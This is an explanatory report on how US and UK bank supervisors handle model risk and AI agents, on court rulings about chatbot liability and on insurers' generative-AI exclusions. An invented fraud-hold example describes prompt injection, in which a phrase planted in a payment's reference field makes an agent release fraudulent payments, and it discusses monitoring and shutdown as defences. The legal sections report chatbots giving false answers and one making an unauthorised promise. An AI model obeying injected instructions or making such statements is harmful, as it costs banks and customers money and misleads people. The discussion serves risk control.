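Employers also have some reason to doubt the new dates. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated after the amendment). The new deadlines apply whether or not the standards are ready, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the case for a second delay will be as strong as the case for the first.

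## How banks approve models, and the gap for AI agents

Since 2011, well before the EU proposed its AI Act, US bank supervisors have expected each bank to have a formal process for testing and approving its models. Supervisors are public agencies that send examiners into banks. In banking, a *model* is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. *Model risk management* is how a bank inventories, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. In April 2026, the supervisors left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on model risk management, while banks were competing to adopt agents.

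### The 2011 guidance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says weak governance of those models contributed significantly to the losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with joint guidance known as SR 11-7.

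A bank that follows SR 11-7 keeps an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired. In practice each model has a named owner, who answers for it, and an independent validator, who generally has no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides validation into three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness*: the validator examines the model's design and the evidence for the variables it uses.
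- *Ongoing monitoring*: the bank checks whether people still use the model as intended, and whether its customers, products or markets have changed.
- *Outcomes analysis*: the bank compares the model's estimates with what happened.

If a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 450 do, the bank should adjust the model, rebuild it or restrict its use. Under the guidance, banks should hold models they buy to the same standards and review every model at least once a year.

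The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, validators need an incentive to look for faults, the technical competence to find them, and enough influence in the bank to get them fixed.

The people who use a model are poor substitutes because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A trader whose bonus depends on a model's valuations will complain if it values her investments too low but may say nothing if it values them too high.

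The doctors who signed Cigna's denials were supposed to check each claim, whereas a validator would have checked the system that flagged the claims. The validator could have compared a few hundred flagged claims with the patients' records to estimate how often the system was wrong. An independent estimate like this is useful even when a person signs every decision, because people who review single cases tend to trust the system.

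### What changed in April 2026

Banks had long complained that the process was burdensome and out of date. In October 2025, the American Bankers Association, their main lobby group, said the guidance predated advances in technology and needed updating (ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025)). The OCC had already said that month that it would stop giving banks with less than $30 billion in assets negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly they validated models (ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025)).

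On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
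| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticize the bank | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the substance of the earlier guidance. It still describes the three parts of validation and says that effective challenge requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

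The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank could therefore avoid the guidance by automating decisions with a simple enough list of rules, and the EU AI Act's definition of AI allows the same under that law.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's existing risk practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The American Banker article accepts that rules designed for stable statistical models fitted language models badly and slowed banks down. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, and predicts that examiners will ask about agents anyway.

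In the bulletin that announced the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't seem to have done so by mid-November, though the evidence for this is only indirect. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's account of recent regulation, covers the April guidance and a framework that state bank supervisors released in September, but doesn't mention a request.

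### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with Bulletin 2026-54 (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026) and a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, as in the Census Bureau's survey. The wording follows an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). A system doesn't have to outperform people to count, and the term includes tools that answer employees' general questions. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

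The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as testing, privacy and vendor risk, under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

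Four illustrative tiers apply this principle. The table condenses the version in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; serious effects that are hard to reverse | Making payments, deciding on credit instantly, releasing fraud holds |
| 2. High | Acts while a person monitors it, or weighs heavily in a decision | Helping to assess loan applications, sending messages to customers |
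| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summarizing documents for credit memos |
| 4. Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

Examiners can also consider how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can explain the system's output, and where the system came from. The OCC gives no formula for combining these factors and assigns no fixed controls to any tier.

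The framework sets no requirements for banks, and the OCC says it doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer.

Examiners were already asking about agents before the framework appeared. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks of all sizes what limits they place on agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions afterwards, and how it would shut one down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). They also asked about Chinese-developed models. Reuters' unnamed sources said the regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

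### An agent that releases fraud holds

A *fraud hold* stops a suspicious payment until somebody has checked it. In this invented example, a bank holds 2,000 payments a day, worth $1,000 each on average, of which 1,900 are genuine and 100 are fraudulent. Staff spend five minutes on each, or about 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people. The bank wants an agent that runs on a developer's language model to read the customer's history, message the customer if necessary, and, without anyone's approval, release the payments that appear genuine.

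The bank starts by entering the agent in its inventory. For a conventional model, the entry might give its purpose, owner and version. In its supervisory framework, the OCC suggests adding who provides the agent, what systems it can reach, how the bank monitors it, and what takes over if it fails. The OCC also suggests describing the agent's limits "in terms that can be tested" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). "Helps with fraud" would be too vague. The bank could check the agent's logs against a description such as "May release transfers under $5,000, may not change a customer's phone number, and must refer every customer over 80 to a person". If the agent changed a phone number, the bank could treat that as a control failure even if the new number was correct.

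Next, the bank assigns a tier. Releasing fraud holds is one of the OCC's examples of a Tier 1 use, because the agent acts alone and the bank may never get the money back. If the same agent only recommended a release and a clerk had to approve it, the bank could argue for Tier 2 or even Tier 3. That is sensible if the clerk really checks, but it also gives the bank a reason to add a clerk who doesn't, much as a nominal recruiter could help a vendor argue that its software isn't high-risk in Europe. The OCC warned against reducing a human role to "a nominal click", according to Crowell & Moring. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight, so an examiner could reasonably ask how many releases each clerk approves in an hour.

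### Where validation falls short

The validator can then test the agent on several months of old holds. Suppose the agent releases all the genuine payments and 2 percent of the fraudulent ones. On an average day, that would let through two fraudulent payments, worth $2,000. If the bank needed 20 fewer people at $30 an hour, it would save $4,800 a day in wages. This looks like a good result by the standards of outcomes analysis.

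But the old payments came from fraudsters who weren't trying to fool this agent. In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in the text a language model processes, and the model can follow them. Suppose a criminal discovers that putting a certain phrase in a payment's reference field makes the agent release the payment every time, and soon half of all fraudulent payments contain that phrase.

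| | Average day in the test | Average day under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments held | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent payments released | 2 | 51 |
| Money lost | $2,000 | $51,000 |
| All payments released | 1,902 | 1,951 |

Fraudsters adapt to conventional fraud models too, for instance by splitting one large payment into several small ones. But they may be able to manipulate an agent by writing instructions in a payment's reference field, which wouldn't work on a scoring formula. The validator of an agent therefore has to invent attacks as well as replay old cases, and she can't be sure she has thought of the one a criminal will use.

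An agent may also give different answers to the same question. If it wrongly releases a particular fraudulent payment one time in twenty, it has a 95 percent chance of passing a single test of that payment. The validator would have to repeat the test about 60 times to cut the chance of missing the fault to 5 percent. One test is enough for a conventional formula because it gives the same answer every time.

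Conceptual soundness is harder to assess too. In a simple credit-scoring model, the validator can see how much weight each variable has. The bank probably can't inspect a developer's language model this way, and even the developer can't fully explain its output. The April guidance already recognized that comparison with other models may be more practical than theoretical analysis in some cases. The bank could also compare the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff. The validator would then know how often the agent is right, but would have little idea when to expect errors.

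A bank's approval of an agent may not stay valid for long. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognizes that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough when new prompts or model updates change its behavior. The bank might approve the agent in February, and the developer might update the language model in March. The supplier of the fraud software might even use a model from another company, one with which the bank has no contract, an arrangement Greenberg Traurig calls "fourth-party". Here developers do have some power over what the bank has handed to AI, since they can change the agent's behavior without any decision by the bank. If the bank has the bargaining power, it can negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes, and retest the agent after each one.

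### Approval, monitoring and shutdown

The head of fraud operations gets the credit for the lower wage bill, so she shouldn't judge whether the tests were good enough for the agent to go live. Effective challenge requires someone outside her department who understands the attacks and can refuse approval. That person can also approve less than the department asked for. For example, the agent could release only payments under $500 to people the customer has paid before, while clerks handle the rest. This limit would cap the loss on each payment the agent releases, even if the tests had missed an attack.

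Monitoring is difficult because the agent could appear to work normally throughout the attack. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that a system can run without technical faults while taking harmful actions. The total number of payments released would rise by less than 3 percent, so an alarm set for a 10 percent increase would not go off. If customers took ten days to report the missing money, the bank would lose about $500,000 before the first complaint.

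A daily sample would work much better. If clerks re-examined 100 randomly chosen released payments each day, they would normally find about one fraudulent payment every ten days. During the attack, they would find two or three a day, assuming they recognized them all. Checking the sample would take one person about eight hours, so the bank could keep one of its 21 reviewers and probably detect the attack on the first or second day. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A sample this size is still a weak defense against such events, because it would probably miss a single fraudulent payment of $2 million.

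When the clerks find the attack, the bank has to stop the agent. The OCC's framework mentions kill switches, which turn a system off, and circuit breakers, which suspend it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Once the agent is off, the bank still has 2,000 held payments a day and only one person to check them, who can handle about 96. The other customers wait for their money unless the bank can borrow trained staff from elsewhere. Supervisors in the euro area are asking banks to make sure they can switch off AI systems and restart them in a controlled manner, according to the Reuters report. A bank that has dismissed its fraud clerks might have to rehire some of them to do this.

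The bank also has to find out whose money it released. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to reverse harmful ones. A log that records only "released" wouldn't help much, because the bank would need the text the agent read, the model version it used and the permissions it had at the time.

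Several agents working in sequence would make all of this harder. If one agent verifies the customer, another scores the payment and a third releases it, each could pass its own test, yet an error by one could still carry over to the next. The American Banker article argues that SR 11-7's system of named owners suited individual models and doesn't settle who is responsible for a chain of agents. An obvious remedy would be to name an owner for the whole process as well as for each agent, but the process owner would need authority over several departments.

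### Whether other firms should copy the process

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Other industries could borrow two parts of this approach.

The first is an independent check. At Commonwealth Bank, someone outside the call-center division could have compared the claimed fall in calls with the number staff were answering, and would probably have found the problem before the bank announced the 45 job cuts. The second is good records, including the results of tests with planted errors. Those results would have shown the business-software company roughly how many defects its reviewers missed.

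Validation can take a lot of staff time, especially for software that changes often. Suppose a retailer uses 50 AI tools, each updated six times a year, and a full validation takes one person three weeks. Validating every tool after every update would take 900 weeks of work a year, or about 20 full-time employees. If only five tools could do serious harm and needed full validation after each update, and the other 45 got a one-day check each year, two people could do almost all the work. A firm that copied the validation without the tiers would probably abandon it quickly, or slow every project so much that employees used AI without approval.

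A small firm may have no one who is both competent and independent. The American Bankers Association wants voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers, which could spare each customer from repeating the same basic tests. But a certificate can't cover every risk. The April guidance notes that similar models can present different risks at two banks, depending on how each bank uses them. For example, a supplier could certify that its model resists common attacks without knowing that a customer will let the model release payments.

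Critics also worry that firms will produce the paperwork without actually challenging the systems it covers. The American Banker article notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both collapsed in accounting scandals. It suggests asking whether a bank can immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. That test is useful, but naming someone who can't stop the agent only establishes who to blame if something goes wrong.

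It is hard to measure whether the approval process works, because nobody can count the losses a bad model would have caused if a validator hadn't rejected it. The delay and the salaries are easy to see. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that AI adoption is "often outpacing" firms' ability to put controls in place. If so, the firms that most need an approval process may also be the least willing to accept the delay.

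Even a good approval process has little to do with how many staff remain, the last of the deployer's four decisions, except where the firm needs people to take over from a system it has shut down.

### Whether it works without a supervisor

Influence is the hardest part of effective challenge for organizations outside banking to copy. A bank validator who says no can point out that an examiner may read her report, while a validator at a retailer depends entirely on managers who may want the project to go ahead.

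A firm's own losses could sometimes motivate it to check its models without an examiner. A bank that misprices its investments loses money, so it has good reason to keep the people who check its pricing models. But a health insurer can profit from wrongly denying claims, so a validator who proved that its software did this hundreds of times a week would cost it money. Without a regulator or a court to back her, she would need unusually principled managers to act on her report.

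American banks now face less supervision, which is testing how much of the process they keep. Since November 2, 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners have also been less free to issue a *matter requiring attention*, a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem. They need a violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. At $51,000 a day, the attack on the fraud-hold agent would cost less than $19 million over a year, or about 0.06 percent of the assets of a $30 billion bank, so an examiner who saw the weakness beforehand might only be able to raise it informally.

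Consumer protection and money-laundering laws still apply to an agent's actions as they do to an employee's. According to the American Banker article, Congress's audit office judged SR 11-7 to be in substance a rule, though the agencies called it guidance. Banks that remember this may treat the new documents as more binding than their wording suggests.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, set out five principles for model risk management in a 2023 statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, and the authority expects them to make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover some generative AI that the American guidance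 excludes. But the authority did not write it with autonomous agents in mind, and a British validator would face the same difficulties with the fraud-hold agent.

Large banks often operate in both the United States and Britain and can use the same AI models in each. If they cut their validation teams in the United States over the next few years but keep them in Britain, that would be fairly good evidence that they had kept validators more because of supervisors than out of self-interest.

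## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and insurers' AI exclusions

No supervisor asks most companies outside banking how they test their AI, but people harmed by it can sue them. A successful lawsuit moves the loss from the customer to the firm, which raises *s*, the term in the review condition for the share of an error's cost that the firm bears. Liability insurance then moves most of the loss from the firm to its insurer. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard clauses they can use to refuse cover for harm from generative AI. If an insurer uses one, the loss stays with the firm.

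### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after traveling.

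Moffatt flew at full price, claimed the difference, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

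Moffatt's claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because Moffatt was its customer.
2. What it said was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It was negligent. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of a website to trust.
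5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The third element matters most for human review. Rivers didn't specify how much testing or checking would have been reasonable, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show that it regularly tested its chatbot's answers might have a defense.

The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The fares listed in the decision imply damages of C$670.88. Two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

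The ruling offers limited support for the claim in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems say on their behalf. As Business Law Today acknowledges, it isn't a court decision, and courts don't have to follow it. Rivers decided the case from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never submitted the relevant text, so another airline with similar terms might win if it submitted them.

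### Later rulings in Germany and China

A German court has since reached a similar result with fuller reasoning. In April 2025, the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, falsely told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favor on May 12, 2026.

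Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no such error. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means for Aesthetify to communicate with customers, and that Aesthetify had enough control over it. As proof of that control, the court noted that after the complaint Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the word. The court also compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the company offering it.

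Aesthetify had to pay €260 in costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the violation. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had wrongly linked them to subscription scams. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only after someone reported an obvious violation, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. Google both develops AI and runs the search engine, so the case does little to separate a deployer's responsibility from a developer's.

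A Chinese user lost a similar case. In June 2025 he asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that an AI system can't make legally binding promises by itself and that the developer hadn't authorized this one to speak for the company, Sixth Tone reported. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and hold its provider liable only if it was at fault, so a wrong answer alone isn't enough.

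DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and Hamm cases as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot as to an ordinary web page. The Hangzhou ruling differs less from these cases than it appears to, because Moffatt's claim also depended on fault, and Rivers awarded damages for a careless statement without deciding that the chatbot had made a contract. It was also much more reasonable for Moffatt to rely on an airline for information about its own fares than for the Chinese user to rely on a general-purpose app for information about a university its provider didn't run.

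The law is less settled on whether a company is bound by what its chatbot agrees to. In American law, an agent can bind a company if it has *apparent authority*, meaning that the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent may act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a branded chatbot in an official customer-service role could meet this test. A customer who was promised a 10 percent refund would have a good argument, but one who talked the chatbot into selling a car for a dollar would not, because no reasonable person would believe the company had authorized that.

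### When the claim reaches the vendor

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use, and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* cites a further ruling from March 2026.

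Those 2024 and 2025 rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminated. But the theory gives vendors an unusual interest in how their customers staff recruiting, because a vendor looks more like an employer's agent when the employer hands over more of the decision. If recruiters really examined every application, Workday could argue more convincingly that it only supplied a tool. Employers don't escape liability either, since a company is generally responsible for what its agents do on its behalf.

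A deployer that has to pay for its AI's mistake may try to recover the money from its vendor, but the contract usually limits how much it can get. Contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $2,000 a month for a chatbot could recover at most $24,000, however large its loss. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, and some require the customer to reimburse the vendor if a third party sues the vendor. Small retailers usually have to accept the standard terms, though a large bank can negotiate better ones.

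Vendors have a fair argument for such liability caps, because they don't control how customers use a chatbot. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability for a $2,000 subscription would have to raise the price considerably. But the vendor can often reduce the chatbot's error rate for all its customers at once, while each customer can only catch errors one at a time. When the contract puts nearly the whole loss on the deployer, the deployer has a reason to check the answers, but the vendor's main reason to improve them is to keep its customers.

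The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract. Mobley could sue Workday regardless of its contracts with employers, and a patient misled by Aesthetify's chatbot could in principle try to sue the firm that built the chatbot.

### What the standard exclusions remove

Most American businesses have *commercial general liability* insurance. It covers bodily injury and property damage under one heading, and *personal and advertising injury*, which includes defamation, under another. Before 2026 these policies generally didn't mention AI, so they could cover harm AI caused. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover.

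The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US insurers use. It published the new clauses in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Each is an *exclusion endorsement*, an addition to a policy that removes a kind of loss from cover, and insurers can choose whether to use it. The table also includes a broader exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for other types of policy.

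| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
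| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims arising out of any use, deployment or development of AI |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. Berkley's definition also covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A tool that scores job applicants would clearly fall under Berkley's exclusion but might fall outside ISO's. Berkley also excludes claims about a company's AI policies, or about its failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

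The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. By the same reasoning, an email that a chatbot drafts and an employee approves could still count as arising out of generative AI, because the exclusions make no allowance for human review.

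None of the three ISO forms would have affected a case like Moffatt's. A customer who paid too much for a ticket has suffered no injury, property damage or defamation, so general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover the loss anyway. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, is more likely to cover it, and Berkley wrote its exclusion partly for those policies.

The risk of many claims at once gives insurers a better reason for caution than the size of any single claim. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If their chatbots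 fail independently, the insurer pays about 100 claims, or $10 million, in a typical year. If all the retailers use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer would need very large reserves to survive the bad year.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know.

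The best available numbers are counts of regulatory filings, because many US insurers have to file new policy wording with each state. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can produce dozens of these records. If each insurer had filed one form in all 49 states concerned and the District of Columbia, 2,369 records would represent only about 47 insurers. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an earlier analysis, which found that seven insurers had made more than 60 percent of the filings.

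An insurer may also file a form and never use it. Big "I" describes filings as a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may apply only to customers they consider risky. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. By April 2026, regulators had approved over 41 percent of the filings and rejected less than 1 percent. They usually rejected a filing because its wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly.

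The broker Gallagher says the AI exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. But in November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* described their rollout as limited. It advised companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which can also apply to AI claims.

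Some forecasts were much bolder. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells the cover that businesses would then need. The lawyer Alana McMullin also expects insurers to adopt them quickly, but points out that broad AI exclusions make policies less attractive to customers, so competition could slow adoption.

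### Buying AI cover

A few insurers sell the cover that others are excluding. Armilla, a startup that works through the Lloyd's of London market, has offered it since May 2025. Its policies pay for claims against a business whose AI product underperforms and harms someone. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Testudo designed its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. It covers defamation, financial loss from AI errors, injury, property damage and disclosure of private data. According to Big “I”, Testudo wouldn't at first insure AI developers, or companies that modify a foundation model to build their own system.

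A $50 million limit is more than most retailers would need but very little for the largest developers. Lewin-Smith says they would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The conditions can make AI cover narrower than it appears. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A retailer might lose its cover if a vendor changed the model behind its chatbot, even if the retailer didn't know about the change. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which, read literally, could include almost any large language model. Contractors have even fewer options. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy for them among state-licensed insurers.

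Insurers often run simulations to see how often an AI system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, which gives the customer something close to an outside audit. But these simulations don't measure how many of those mistakes the customer's employees would catch. Testudo promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes its policy easier to buy but means it may learn little about how a company's employees check the AI's work.

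### A retailer's chatbot defames a competitor

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking at least $110 million from Google over an AI-written search summary. The company says the summary included a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers canceled their contracts after reading the summary. An organization that deploys AI could face a similar but smaller claim.

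In this invented example, a retailer of baby products has a customer service chatbot that falsely tells several customers that a rival's car seats have failed safety tests. The rival sues for lost sales. The retailer pays $120,000 in legal costs and settles for $300,000. Its general liability policy has a $1 million limit and a $10,000 deductible, and covers legal costs on top of the limit.

| The retailer's policy and the lawsuit | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
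|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $410,000 | $10,000 |
| CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached | $0 | $420,000 |
| Either attached, but the rival also sues over an employee's own emails | $210,000 | $210,000 |

The third row applies a rule that usually favors policyholders. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if the policy could cover any part of it. So if an employee had repeated the accusation in emails she wrote herself, the insurer would pay all $120,000 of the legal costs. The example assumes that $100,000 of the settlement relates to her emails, so the insurer would also pay that amount minus the deductible.

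CG 35 08 wouldn't affect this claim because it only removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at $24,000, the retailer in the second row still loses at least $396,000. An AI policy like Testudo's might pay instead, since it lists defamation as a covered risk, but Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* says such products aren't yet widely adopted.

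The retailer could contest the insurer's refusal. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and Policyholder Pulse argues that an AI exclusion can't be so broad that it makes the policy worthless to a company that uses AI for everything. No leading case has tested that argument yet. If the chatbot made its false statements before the retailer renewed its policy with the exclusion, the earlier policy might still cover them.

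Even without an AI exclusion, the retailer has to act once it learns of the error. General liability policies typically exclude statements the policyholder knew were false, so a manager who ignored the rival's first complaint could give the insurer another reason not to pay.

### Whether liability makes firms keep reviewers

Suppose the retailer expects one such lawsuit every ten years. It can reduce the risk by having a clerk approve any answer that names another company. The chatbot gives 5,000 such answers a year, and each takes the clerk a minute to check, so at $30 an hour the checks cost $2,500 a year. The clerk catches 80 percent of the false statements that would lead to a lawsuit.

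| Retailer | Its own loss from a lawsuit | Average loss per year | Check saves it | Check costs it | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | $10,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $2,500 | Drop the check |
| Uninsured | $420,000 | $42,000 | $33,600 | $2,500 | Keep the check |
| Uninsured, with $20,000 in assets | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $2,500 | Drop the check |

The exclusion changes the first retailer's decision because it makes the retailer pay for its own mistakes. But insurance doesn't have to discourage checking. The clerk's work would save the insurer $32,800 a year on average, so the insurer could offer a $5,000 discount to customers who do the check, and both sides would gain. The insurer would need a way to verify that the clerk reads the answers. Analysts quoted by Big “I” expect insurers to move partly in this direction by restoring cover for AI use that the customer discloses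 and the insurer can audit.

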